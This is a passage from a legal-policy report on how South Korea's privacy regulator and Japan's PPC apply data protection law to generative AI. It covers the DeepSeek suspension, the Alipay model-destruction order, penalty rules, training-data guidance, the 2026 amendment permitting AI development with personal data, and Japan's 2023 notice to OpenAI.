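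Under the resulting measures, developers should remove from their training data any web pages that expose resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers), phone numbers or bank details. They should also explain clearly how they use users' inputs for training, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

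In June 2024 the commission made recommendations to four companies that build AI into other products, according to Asia Economy's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*. The companies included DeepL, a translation service, and SK Telecom, whose assistant summarises phone calls.

None of these companies was legally required to follow the recommendations, but the PIPC could now judge newcomers by what it had already asked of the rest of the industry, and DeepSeek was the first important case.

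### DeepSeek leaves the app stores

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025. Within weeks the PIPC began an inspection and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed its privacy problems. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from South Korean app stores on 15 February. Fortune (2025) reports that the app still worked for people who had already downloaded it, and that the PIPC advised them to use it with caution.

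The suspension was therefore voluntary, at least formally, although a company under open inspection has good reasons to volunteer. Nam Seok, who headed the PIPC's investigation bureau, later confirmed that the suspension did not result from any sanction, according to Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent data about users in South Korea to companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It received information about users' devices, networks and apps, along with the text of their prompts.

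DeepSeek replied that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that it used Volcano's service to improve the app's security and design. The PIPC answered that this did not require users' prompts. This is convincing because a company can find out which buttons confuse users without exporting their prompts. DeepSeek then stopped sending prompts to Volcano, although accounts of the briefing disagree on whether it did so on 10 March or 10 April.

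Nam objected that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without informing them or obtaining permission. He did not object to foreign processing itself, and said ChatGPT also sends data abroad. The PIPA requires either notice or permission, depending on what the recipient does with the data.

DeepSeek also trained on users' prompts without properly explaining this or letting them opt out. It added an opt-out on 17 March. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and did not say how the company would destroy data or whom users could contact. DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, which requires a guardian's consent under the PIPA, but it had no way to check users' ages until it introduced age checks during the inspection.

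The policy had also listed users' typing rhythm among the data collected. DeepSeek said it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data anywhere.

### What the PIPC ordered and what it recommended

On 24 April the PIPC gave DeepSeek seven recommendations of two kinds, but no orders. According to Asia Economy's account of the briefing, the PIPC issues correction recommendations for clear breaches of the law, and improvement recommendations where a breach is unclear but a change is still needed.

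| What DeepSeek should do | Kind of recommendation | Effect if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a legal basis for sending data abroad | Correction | Same as an order |
| Destroy the prompts sent to Volcano immediately | Correction | Same as an order |
| Publish its privacy policy in Korean | Correction | Same as an order |
| Follow the 2024 measures for language model companies | Improvement | Not an order |
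| Find and destroy any data collected from children | Improvement | Not an order |
| Improve security in all its systems | Improvement | Not an order |
| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Improvement | Not an order |

If DeepSeek accepted the correction recommendations within ten days, the law would treat it as having received a corrective order. It would then have 60 days to report on everything in the table, and the PIPC planned at least two checks. DeepSeek formally notified the PIPC that it accepted, according to *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025).

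The three corrections therefore became binding because the company consented to them. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, overstates what the PIPC did by describing the whole package, including the local representative, as a corrective order. The difference could become expensive under the new penalty rules, which punish companies for ignoring orders but not for ignoring improvement recommendations.

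The PIPC did not include the missing opt-out among the corrections, perhaps because DeepSeek had already added one. It seems to have considered the opt-out sufficient. It did not require DeepSeek to ask for consent before training on prompts, or to remove Korean users' earlier prompts from any model trained on them.

### After the app returned

DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy on 28 April 2025, and downloads resumed the same day. Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls this a partial acceptance. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted.

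The later record does not clarify what happened on Volcano's servers. Digital Policy Alert marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the PIPC presented a finding on DeepSeek in the final of a government competition for good administrative practice. The presentation suggests that the commission was pleased with the outcome, but it is poor evidence on that question.

Two weeks later the PIPC announced that companies had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 measures due in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). DeepSeek's deadline fell around the end of June, so the total may include its case.

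European authorities were more confrontational than the PIPC. Italy banned DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, after the company said that EU law did not apply to it. In June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of its data transfers to China, and left them to decide whether to block it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) contrasts the European approach with the PIPC's "cooperative compliance", which brought the service back in about ten weeks.

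Under the Korean approach, users got an opt-out, an age check and a policy they could read, but DeepSeek avoided a penalty for transfers that the PIPC considered a clear breach. In July 2024 the commission had imposed a penalty of about 2 billion won on another Chinese company, the online shop AliExpress, for sending customers' data to foreign sellers without proper consent. DeepSeek probably benefited from cooperating early and from facing a preliminary inspection instead of a full investigation.

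### The model that Alipay had to destroy

The PIPC was much stricter in a January 2025 case about payments. Customers can pay in Apple's App Store with Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Apple wanted to know whether these customers would have enough money to cover their purchases, so the payment company Alipay calculated a score for each of them.

Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users three times between April and July 2018 to help it build the scoring model. The data included account balances, recent payments, and hashed phone numbers and email addresses (converted into codes by a formula). From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. Many of them had never linked Kakao Pay to an Apple account, and some used Android phones.

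According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent the data abroad without valid consent and received a penalty of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million). Apple used Alipay as a processor without naming it in its privacy policy, which breached the PIPA's rule on transfers abroad (Article 28-8). Apple received a penalty of 2.4 billion won and a small fine.

Alipay paid no penalty, but the PIPC ordered it to destroy the scoring model, which Alipay could have kept if it had only had to delete the data. The commission reasoned that Alipay had built the model on data it had received unlawfully, and that destroying the model would address "the root cause" of the breaches.

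The decision also affects companies that put someone else's chatbot on their sites. According to the PIPC, a company that uses a foreign processor must disclose this in its privacy policy. If the recipient takes on its own responsibility for the data, it is no longer a processor, and the sender needs a legal basis such as consent. For example, an airline could send passengers' questions to a foreign developer after naming the developer in its policy. If the developer also trained a model on the questions for its own benefit, the airline would probably need the passengers' consent.

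### Could a language model meet the same fate?

The PIPC imposed the remedy because the model came from an unlawful transfer. It did not ask whether personal data remained inside the model, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree. Nothing in this reasoning limits the remedy to scoring models, so under it, the developer of a language model could not avoid the remedy by proving that the model's weights are anonymous.

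Korean law requires the PIPC's orders to be proportionate. Destroying a general language model because of one unlawful batch of data would be hard to defend if a filter or partial retraining could fix most of the harm. Such a model learns from billions of pages, most of them unconnected to any breach, and millions of people may depend on it for harmless work. Alipay's model had a single purpose, used the unlawfully transferred data for it, and scored the people whose data Kakao Pay had sent.

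Iruda would have been a much better candidate for an order to destroy the model. Scatter Lab built it from messages that the company had no right to use, and without them little would have been left to protect. The same is true of a chatbot that a company has fine-tuned on customers' private letters. In that case, the PIPC could order the company to destroy the fine-tuned version and go back to the original model, which would cost far less than training a new one.

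The DeepSeek case suggests that the commission doesn't want to take stronger measures than it has to. Three months after the Alipay decision, it asked for the prompts at Volcano to be destroyed but took no action against the model. An order against the model would also have achieved little, since DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and other people had already downloaded them.

Min writes that Europe's authorities have so far focused on the underlying data, while the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally made companies give up their algorithms. European authorities can also order the erasure of a model under the EDPB's opinion, so the difference is more in practice than in powers. South Korea has ordered the erasure of a model, though one far simpler than a language model.

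### Siri's transcripts and an unanswered inbox

The PIPC has decided several cases involving AI services since then, though none comparable to DeepSeek's. In July 2026 it fined two Apple subsidiaries a combined 252 million won and ordered corrective measures over the voice assistant Siri, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026). Until August 2019, Apple collected recordings of users and transcripts of those recordings without consent. That October it began asking for consent to collect the recordings, but not the transcripts.

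The decision matters for chatbots with a voice mode because a company with permission to keep audio of a conversation cannot assume that it may also keep the text, which is easier to search and train on. The decision came almost seven years after Apple changed its practice, and by then people were using very different assistants.

The commission has also been checking whether people can exercise their rights. The PIPA has no explicit rule on extraterritorial reach, but the PIPC applies the law to foreign companies based partly on whether they offer services to people in South Korea. The commission relies on the companies' local representatives to deal with these people. In September 2025 it told 16 foreign companies, including OpenAI, to change their representatives because they had Korean subsidiaries but had appointed somebody else, according to Asia Economy's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc.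 Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*.

A year later the arrangement still did not work well. On 9 September 2026 the PIPC made improvement recommendations to Wrtn, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Tesla's Korean subsidiary and Nike, according to the news site NewsTomato (2026). Wrtn had not answered questions about people's rights over their data, and DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese. OpenAI's representative gave callers an email address, but nobody replied to the emails they sent there.

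These are only recommendations, but an unanswered email is more serious than it sounds beside the transfer of 40 million people's data. However good the law is, someone who cannot get a reply cannot use any of their other rights, such as having a letter deleted or a false answer corrected.

### Penalties of up to 10%

Ordinary penalties under the PIPA can reach 3% of a company's total revenue. The company may exclude revenue unrelated to the violation, but since 2023 it has had to prove that the revenue is unrelated. In August 2025, the PIPC imposed a penalty of 134.7 billion won on a telecoms company after the data of over 23 million users leaked. This was still the largest penalty for a leak when Chambers' guide appeared in March 2026.

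More large leaks prompted the National Assembly to amend the law in February 2026. Since September the maximum has been 10% in three situations, set out in Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*:

- A company that has already received a penalty commits another breach within three years, intentionally or through gross negligence.
- A breach committed intentionally or through gross negligence affects at least ten million people.
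- A data leak happens because a company did not comply with a corrective order.

If a company has no revenue, or its revenue is hard to calculate, the maximum penalty is 5 billion won (about $3.5 million). This could matter for a free chatbot. The PIPC must reduce penalties for companies that have invested in data protection, for example in staff and equipment, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

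The new maximum is higher than the GDPR's 4%, but few chatbot companies are close to facing it. OpenAI's 2023 sanction was a fine, not a penalty, and is more than three years old, so it would not make OpenAI a repeat offender. DeepSeek is more exposed in one respect, because the third situation could apply if it had accepted the correction recommendations but left the prompts at Volcano, and somebody then stole them. The third situation would not apply if DeepSeek had only ignored the recommendation to answer users in Korean.

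The second situation is the one large developers should worry about. A popular chatbot can easily have ten million users in a country of about 52 million people, and the rule covers any violation serious enough for a penalty, not only a leak. A company that knowingly trained on all its Korean users' sensitive conversations without a legal basis might qualify. Proving intent or gross negligence would be difficult. The amendment makes chief executives ultimately responsible for data protection, so they may find it harder to claim they knew nothing.

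Companies must now also warn people about some suspected leaks before confirming them. Critics cited by Kim (2026) in *A '10% hacking fine' that benefits only the government* object that the fines do not go to the victims. Victims can sue for damages, but according to Chambers' guide, they often struggle to prove their case.

### The letter and the doctor before the PIPC

The resident with the hospital letter has a good argument from the Iruda case, because in both cases the company trained on something it had received for another purpose. DeepSeek's opt-out offers the company only limited support as a precedent, because health data count as sensitive under the PIPA and need a separate legal basis. In November 2024 the PIPC imposed a penalty of 21.6 billion won on Meta for using sensitive data about people's religion, politics and sexual orientation to target advertising without their consent.

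When the resident asks for deletion, the company must be able to receive and answer the request in Korean. It should remove the letter from the conversation log and the training set. The PIPC probably wouldn't order the company to destroy a general model because of one letter, but it might if the company had built a medical chatbot mainly from patients' letters without their consent.

These cases help the doctor less, because none of them concerned a false statement that a chatbot made about someone. The PIPA does require personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correction, so the doctor could demand that the company block the claim about a suspension. If the company failed to reply, the PIPC, judging by its recent practice, would probably first recommend that the company improve its complaints procedure. That would help people who complain later, but patients could keep reading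 the false answer in the meantime.

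## South Korea: from guidance on scraping to a statutory permission

In its inspections, the PIPC told individual companies what to fix, but developers also wanted to know which legal basis allowed them to train on personal data. KLRI's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the state's legislation research institute, reports that developers consider the lack of a clear legal basis other than consent their greatest difficulty.

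The PIPC addressed this for publicly available data in July 2024 and for users' data in August 2025, in non-binding guidance. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended the law to let companies develop AI with personal data they collected for another purpose, without removing names or other identifying details, if the PIPC approves. The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027.

### Legitimate interests for public web pages

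Before the 2024 guide, companies had no established way to train lawfully on public data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Learning via SNS and Blogs, Is It Okay?* The PIPC consulted academics, companies and civil society groups, and also looked at foreign approaches. *Government sets new standards for handling public data in AI development* mentions three. The UK was consulting on whether developers had a legitimate interest in scraped data, France had set criteria for relying on legitimate interest, and an American bill would have excluded publicly available information from the definition of personal data. The PIPC's approach is much closer to the French one than to the American one.

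The guide, published on 17 July 2024, treats personal data as publicly available if anyone can lawfully access them. According to Shin & Kim (2024), a Seoul law firm, this includes blogs, books, broadcasts, Wikipedia, legally required disclosures, and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Unlike in India, it does not matter whether the people concerned published the data themselves. Private conversations and posts that only some people can see do not count. The guide covers foreign developers if they offer services to people in South Korea, or if their use of Koreans' data affects people there.

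A company that relies on legitimate interests has to meet three conditions:

- **A legitimate purpose.** The company should define it as specifically as possible. Both its commercial interests and wider benefits to society count, but building AI for cyberattacks, surveillance or phishing does not.
- **Necessity.** The data must be substantially relevant to the purpose, and the company must not collect more than is reasonable. It should decide in advance what it needs and leave out the rest.
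- **A clear balance in the company's favour.** Its interest must *clearly* outweigh the rights of the people in the data.

The word "clearly" makes the Korean test stricter on paper than the European one. The GDPR lets a company go ahead unless people's interests outweigh its own, so equal interests are enough there but not in South Korea. The practical difference is probably smaller, because the PIPC, like the EDPB, lets a company strengthen its case by adding safeguards and making it easy for people to exercise their rights. The guide does not require every safeguard it lists, but Shin & Kim think most companies will be unsure whether they pass the test, and suggest that they adopt many of the listed safeguards.

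Necessity is a more useful limit for specialised models than for general ones, because a company building a tool to summarise contracts has no reason to copy personal blogs, while the developer of a general chatbot can argue that almost any page is relevant.

### From the purpose to the finished product

The PIPC's generative AI guidelines of 6 August 2025 cover four stages: setting a purpose, choosing a strategy, training, and deployment. At the first stage, a company should define what the system is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and how people might misuse it. The company must then find a legal basis for each kind of data. The guidelines confirm legitimate interests as a basis for training on public data.

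A company chooses a strategy by deciding how to get a model, and its duties depend on that choice. Suppose an airline wants a customer service chatbot. If it buys access to a commercial model, it cannot inspect the training data or change how the developer works, so its main protection is the contract. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, says the PIPC recommends, at least for sensitive data, business versions that by default neither keep customers' data nor train on it. Using one should also help the airline treat the developer as a processor.

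If the airline downloads a model with openly published weights, the questions can stay on its own servers. But the airline should check where the model's training data came from and whether the developer obtained it lawfully, which is hard when the developer publishes little about its data. The airline should also watch for new versions and install security patches promptly. Updates can matter for privacy too. For example, if the developer retrains the model without someone's data, the airline's site will still use the model trained on that data until the airline switches to the new version.

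An airline that builds its own model is responsible for everything, from collecting the text to monitoring the chatbot's answers. The company in the invented example builds its own model, though few airlines would.

The PIPC also advises companies that process sensitive data or large amounts of personal data to carry out an impact assessment. They should trace personal data from collection to output, look for risks such as leaks, false answers and attacks that infer personal details, and plan how to reduce those risks. Only public bodies are required to do this, whereas Indonesia's law and the GDPR also require private companies to assess high-risk processing.

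At the training stage, a company should leave out pages that their owners have marked off limits to scrapers. Before training, it should remove resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and credit card numbers, and delete, pseudonymise or anonymise sensitive data. It should also fine-tune the model to answer safely and test how well the model resists attacks.

According to Baker McKenzie, the PIPC wants developers to pseudonymise or anonymise data immediately after collecting them. A developer can do this with card numbers, but a general chatbot would be much less useful if its training data named no politicians, authors or scientists. Developers will probably remove identifiers that nobody needs in an answer and keep most names.

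Before releasing the chatbot, the company should test it for accuracy and privacy risks and fix what it finds. After deployment, it should publish and enforce rules on acceptable use, explain what it does with personal data, and give people a way to report harmful answers. Its chief privacy officer should be involved from the beginning. If somebody discovers a serious vulnerability, the company should tell its board or equivalent body, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*.

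Following the guidelines could help a company qualify for the reduced penalties that reward investment in data protection. Baker McKenzie thinks it will give companies an affirmative defence when the PIPC investigates a data breach, but that seems too confident because the guidelines aren't binding.

### When a company may reuse prompts

Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that wants to train on its users' conversations has four options, which Shin & Kim link to particular articles of the PIPA.

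A company can train on users' conversations under its existing legal basis if training was part of the purpose for which it collected them. For example, a company that asked users at the start for consent both to answer their questions and to train its models does not have to ask again. This option favours companies that describe their purposes broadly, although the PIPC wants purposes to be specific.

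If training was not part of the original purpose, Article 15(3) still allows additional use that is reasonably related to that purpose. Using a conversation in which the chatbot misunderstood a question to correct that mistake seems closely related, but using it to build a different product, such as a tool that screens job applicants, does not. Scatter Lab's use of private chats to build Iruda would probably have failed this test too.

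The company can instead pseudonymise or anonymise the conversations. PIPA permits the use of pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, and KLRI treats this option as already open to AI developers. However, long conversations are hard to pseudonymise because they contain many identifying details besides names.

Finally, the company can find a separate legal basis under Article 18(2), which in practice will often mean asking for separate consent.

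### Filters and deletion requests

The PIPC recommends filtering both what users type and what the chatbot answers. An input filter can block a registration number before it reaches the conversation log. The PIPC also asks for stronger safeguards when a chatbot retrieves information from outside databases.

Companies must also respond to people who exercise their rights. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, a company should offer feasible ways to do so and clearly explain any technical limits. For a deletion request, this presumably means deleting the conversation from the log and the training set, blocking the data in the chatbot's answers, and telling the person if the company cannot remove the data from the model. The PIPC does not seem to expect companies to retrain a model after every request.

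This resembles the "technical limits" in Brazil's deletion rule, but Brazil's wording is in the statute. The PIPC's guidance cannot narrow the right to deletion in the PIPA, so a Korean court could still require more than an explanation and a filter.

In May 2026 the PIPC published a separate guide for people who use generative AI. It answers eight common questions that the commission chose from complaints, policy proposals and consultation cases. The questions include whether a service trains on what people type, how to save or delete conversation history, and what to do if an answer contains personal data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Publishes 'Personal Information Protection Guide' to Address Users' Questions*. The guide also warns about entering work documents and connecting a chatbot to outside services.

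The guide points users to the settings for opting out of training and deleting their chats. Digital Today reports that the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, described opting out as a way for people to keep practical control over their data. The commission had already accepted an opt-out offered by DeepSeek. Opting out or deleting chats does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

### What the amendment permits

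The 2025 guidelines offer little help to a company that holds useful data, has no consent for training, and cannot pseudonymise the data without spoiling them. The 2026 amendment, which combines a bill from each of the two main parties, is meant for this situation. According to BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), new Articles 28-12 to 28-15 cover both the development of new AI and the improvement of existing AI.

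A company must have collected the data lawfully, and it must meet all of the following conditions:

- **Need for the original data.** Developing the AI would be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
- **Safeguards.** The company processes the data in a secure environment, or adds suitable protection if, for example, it uses a cloud service.
- **Benefit and low risk.** The purpose includes promoting the public interest, protecting the data subjects or others, or benefiting society. The risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests must also be manifestly low.

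The English version of PIPC's press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), puts "or" between two of the conditions, the need for original data and the public interest. That would make the permission much wider, since a company could use original data for purely commercial AI as long as pseudonymised data worked badly. But the translation is unofficial, and BKL and Shin & Kim both say that all the conditions must be met.

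A company that meets every condition must still get the PIPC's approval before it starts. The commission can add its own conditions, and it decides which of the PIPA's ordinary rules to suspend. Parliament's legislation committee clarified that approval does not automatically suspend them all. The PIPC can suspend the limits on using data for a new purpose, the rules on sensitive data and registration numbers, the duty to tell people where the company got their data, and the restrictions on using processors abroad. Shin & Kim's account of the bill does not list the rights of access, correction and deletion among the rules that can be suspended, so those rights should still apply.

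The company must describe this use of personal data in its privacy policy. The PIPC must publish the applicant's name and the main points of its review. Riskier projects, such as those involving sensitive data, also need a risk assessment before the PIPC decides, and the PIPC must publish a summary. Applications that closely resemble an approved one can follow a shorter procedure.

Afterwards the PIPC must check regularly that the company is complying. It must stop all processing under the permission if the company obtained approval dishonestly, no longer meets the requirements, breaks a condition, or fails to start within six months without a good reason. It must also do so if changed circumstances mean the project clearly cannot achieve its purpose. The six-month limit should discourage companies from collecting permissions in case they need them later.

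The government promulgated the amendment on 8 September as Act No. 21910, according to Jang's *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (2026). A presidential decree will set out the details. The PIPC published a draft on 23 November, which is open for comment until 4 January 2027 (Newspim, 2026). The draft would require a company to put a named person in charge and to destroy the data once it no longer needs them, according to Segye Ilbo (2026). High-risk projects would also need a prior risk assessment and strict control over access to the data.

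### How an application might work

A phone company whose app records and summarises customers' calls might want to use the stored recordings and transcripts to train a language model that warns people when a caller is probably trying to defraud them. Until now, companies have tested such ideas in South Korea's regulatory sandbox, which temporarily exempts selected projects from certain rules. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (Kwon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government admitted to the sandbox a service that compares callers' voices with recordings of known phone fraudsters.

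The phone company must first show that it collected the recordings lawfully. Its customers may have agreed to the recording, but the people who called them may not have. If the company had no legal basis for keeping the callers' half of the conversation, the new permission does not provide one.

The company then has to explain why altered data would not be good enough. This is easier for the recordings, because disguising the voices could remove a victim's hesitation or a fraudster's tone, which may be important. The argument is weaker for the transcripts, because a line such as "This is the prosecutor's office, and your account is under investigation" is just as suspicious after a program has replaced the names. The PIPC could reasonably approve the use of the original recordings and require the company to pseudonymise the transcripts.

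Preventing fraud clearly benefits society. Whether the risk is manifestly low depends on the model's design. A model that only displays a warning reveals little about the calls it was trained on, but one that writes free text might repeat parts of them. The risk would be greater if the company planned to publish the weights.

Callers mention illnesses and read out registration numbers, so the company would probably need a risk assessment. If the PIPC approved the project, it might lift the limits on using sensitive data and on using the recordings for a new purpose. It might still keep the rules on foreign processors if the company planned to train the model in South Korea. It could also limit how long the company kept the recordings and forbid it to use them for anything else.

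If the company later used the same recordings to improve its general chatbot, it would break that condition, and the PIPC would have to stop the processing. It is unclear whether the company could keep a model it had already trained. The Alipay decision suggests that the PIPC might order it to destroy the model, particularly if the company had lied in its application.

### Is the permission a good idea?

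Supporters say that removing identifying details often removes what a model needs to learn. A robot trained only on blurred faces, for example, may not learn to tell which way a pedestrian is looking. The sandbox already permits some training on data that keeps these details, but its approvals last only two to four years. The PIPC also argues that exemptions in separate industry-promotion laws have not protected privacy well enough, and that such rules belong in the general data protection law. If there is to be a permission at all, this is a good argument for having the privacy regulator control it.

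The commission doubts that asking for more consent would help. In a consultation on wider reforms, with proposals due by the end of 2026, PIPC (2026) says that people face constant requests for consent and understand little of the policies behind them. But people who agree to things without reading them may still object if they find out that a company trained a model on their phone calls, and the amendment gives them no say in the matter. Kwon makes this point about the sandbox, where patients, pedestrians and callers bore some of the risk without having applied to take part.

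Most of the other criticism concerns the PIPC's discretion. Min argues in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the amendment moves the decision from companies, which had to act within enforceable limits, to the regulator, and asks who supervises the regulator. "Social benefit" could describe almost any useful product. KLRI reports doubts about whether the PIPC can assess it concretely, but also a worry that a demanding test would make the permission nearly useless. KLRI itself thinks a profitable project can qualify if it has wider benefits, but that very few companies will be able to show they need the original data.

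The first few decisions are therefore important, especially since similar applications can then follow a shorter route. Outsiders will be able to tell whether the PIPC applied the conditions strictly only if it publishes detailed reasons rather than a brief summary. Detailed reasons would also show other companies what to expect and let critics challenge weak arguments. KLRI also warns that the PIPC needs more staff and expertise to review applications and to check on companies afterwards. If those checks were rare, the permission would protect people less than the text of the law suggests, even if it were hard to get.

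The amendment will probably matter less for general chatbots than its publicity suggests. Jang advises applicants to show benefits such as better security or lower costs for society, rather than rely on convenience or efficient development. Arguing that a chatbot will give better answers is close to the kind of argument Jang expects to fail. A chatbot company may also find it easier to include training in its original purpose for collecting the data, or to argue that training is reasonably related to that purpose, than to ask the PIPC for permission.

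### Purpose limitation in South Korea and the EU

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose normally decides for itself whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, though an authority may review the decision later. The company considers how closely the two purposes are connected, what people could expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and what safeguards it has. Article 15(3) of the PIPA works in a similar way.

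The Korean amendment permits uses that would fail such a test. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for an incompatible purpose needs consent or a specific law that serves an important public objective. Article 59 of the EU's AI Act is one such provision. It lets companies reuse lawfully collected data to develop certain AI systems, but only inside a regulatory sandbox, a limit the Korean amendment does not impose. KLRI considers the Article 59 exception very narrow and thinks it practically impossible to develop a general-purpose AI system under it.

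The Council of the EU's proposed change to the GDPR would still leave the decision with companies. The Korean approach is slower and gives officials more power, but someone outside the company examines the project before training starts. That seems better for a small number of risky projects, but the PIPC could never review every company that wants to learn from its users' conversations.

### The clinic's page and the hospital letter under the Korean guidance

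The company in the invented example can probably rely on legitimate interests to copy the clinic's page and train on it. The page is lawfully accessible to everyone and contains only professional details. It does not matter whether the doctor or the clinic published it. The company should leave the page out if the clinic's website forbids scraping. The company does not need the 2026 permission, because it originally collected the page for training.

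The legal basis for training does not excuse the false claim about a suspension. Under the guidelines, the company should have tested the chatbot for false statements before releasing it and must give the doctor a way to report the answer and have it corrected. A filter that reliably blocks the claim would probably satisfy the PIPC, but the company would have to explain why it could not correct the model itself.

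The company would find it harder to justify training on the resident's hospital letter. Health data need their own legal basis, so it would not be enough to argue that training was reasonably related to explaining the diagnosis. From March 2027 the company could apply to the PIPC for permission to use the original letter, perhaps arguing that a chatbot that explains diagnoses well benefits society. But the model could learn most of the same things from the letter with the resident's name, hospital and dates removed. The PIPC should therefore refuse, and tell the company to pseudonymise the letter or ask the resident for consent.

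## Japan: a warning to OpenAI and a proposal to relax consent

In July 2026, a month before South Korea amended its law, Japan's parliament passed a reform that lets companies skip consent for some AI development. Unlike South Korea's amendment, it does not require them to get the regulator's approval first. Its main provisions may not take effect until July 2028. Until they do, companies must follow the existing Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which dates from 2003. Japan's regulator, usually abbreviated PPC, has the same English name as South Korea's, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

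### Purposes instead of legal bases

Unlike the GDPR, the APPI has no list of legal bases for ordinary personal data. A company may collect and use such data if it specifies a purpose and either publishes that purpose or tells the people concerned. The company does not have to weigh its interests against theirs. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* says that the important questions in Japan are usually about purpose limitation, disclosure to third parties and transfers abroad.

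The Act requires consent mainly in three situations. Article 18 requires it when a company wants to use personal data beyond the purpose it specified. Article 20 requires it before a company obtains sensitive data, such as medical histories, criminal records or beliefs. Article 27 requires it before a company gives personal data to a third party. Each article has exceptions, including for legal duties and for emergencies in which consent is difficult to get.

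Unlike India's law, the Act has no general exclusion for publicly available data. A developer can still copy ordinary personal data from the web if it publishes its purpose. It needs consent to collect sensitive data unless, for example, the person concerned or a news organisation made them public. A developer may therefore copy a neighbour's post saying that a man works in a bakery, but it needs the man's consent to copy the next sentence, which mentions his diabetes.

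Some of the Act's rules, including those on disclosure, accuracy and correction, apply only to data that a company has organised so that it can look people up. A customer database clearly qualifies, but unsorted crawled text may not, and a model's weights fit the description even less well.

### What the PPC asked of OpenAI

On 1 June 2023 the PPC sent OpenAI a notice about ChatGPT, which it summarised the next day in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (PPC, 2023). It told OpenAI not to obtain sensitive data about anyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT, without their prior consent or an exception in Article 20. When OpenAI collected text for machine learning, it was to take four steps:

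1. Make the necessary efforts to keep sensitive data out of what it collects.
2. Reduce any sensitive data that got in anyway, as far as possible and as soon as possible after collection.
3. If it still finds sensitive data, delete them or make the people unidentifiable as soon as possible, and before turning the text into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting sensitive data from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or the PPC asks it to, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

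The four steps are less strict than the ban on collecting sensitive data. A crawler obtains a stranger's medical history when it copies the page, so on a literal reading the developer has already broken the law by the second step. The PPC seems to have accepted some of this collection as unavoidable, as long as the developer cleans the text before training. Brazil's ban on using sensitive data without specific consent creates the same difficulty, but the ANPD has not set out comparable steps.

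All of these steps come before training. The notice did not explain what OpenAI should do about sensitive data that a model had already learned, although ChatGPT had been available for six months.

The PPC also told OpenAI not to handle sensitive data in the prompts of users who had opted out of machine learning, unless it had a legitimate reason. OpenAI had to tell people in Japanese, or publish in Japanese, what it used personal data for. This applied to people who had never used ChatGPT as well as to users, but a page on OpenAI's website would be enough for both.

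### A warning without a penalty

*The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (Ochiai and Hirayama, 2023) describes the notice as administrative guidance under Article 147. OpenAI could not be fined for ignoring it. The PPC would first have had to issue a recommendation and then an order under Article 148. According to PwC (2026), under the current Act a company may face criminal penalties if it keeps breaking the law after receiving an order, but not if it stops.

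Sakamaki (2023) says in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* that the PPC was the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI, after Italy's, and calls the guidance "only a slap on the hand". The PPC said it might take further action if it found new concerns, but it does not appear to have announced any against OpenAI since.

The notice has still been influential. Watanabe (2026), a lawyer, treats it as the origin of the government's current approach in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告*, an account of the Diet's debates on the reform. Under that approach, the government has companies remove or disguise sensitive data before training.

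### Advice for people who write prompts

The PPC published a warning to users of ChatGPT and similar services alongside its summary of the notice. A business that enters personal data in a prompt should check that this falls within the purpose it has specified. If it enters the data without consent and the chatbot company uses it for anything other than producing the answer, the business may be breaking the law. The PPC therefore told businesses to confirm that the chatbot company does not train on such prompts. It gave public bodies similar advice.

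An airline that puts a developer's chatbot on its site is in much the same position as it would be in South Korea. It can argue that it doesn't need passengers' consent if the developer is only its processor, but it probably does need consent if the developer also trains on passengers' questions.

The reform will make developers directly responsible too. A new Article 30-3 forbids processors from using data for anything beyond the work they were hired to do. Watanabe (2026), in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, cites using a customer's data to train a general model as an example of a breach.

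The PPC warned members of the public that a chatbot company may train on what they type, and that the chatbot may later repeat it, accurately or not. It also warned that answers can contain errors about people. It advised users to read the terms of service and decide accordingly. This advice may help someone about to paste in a letter, but not a person whom the chatbot describes to someone else.

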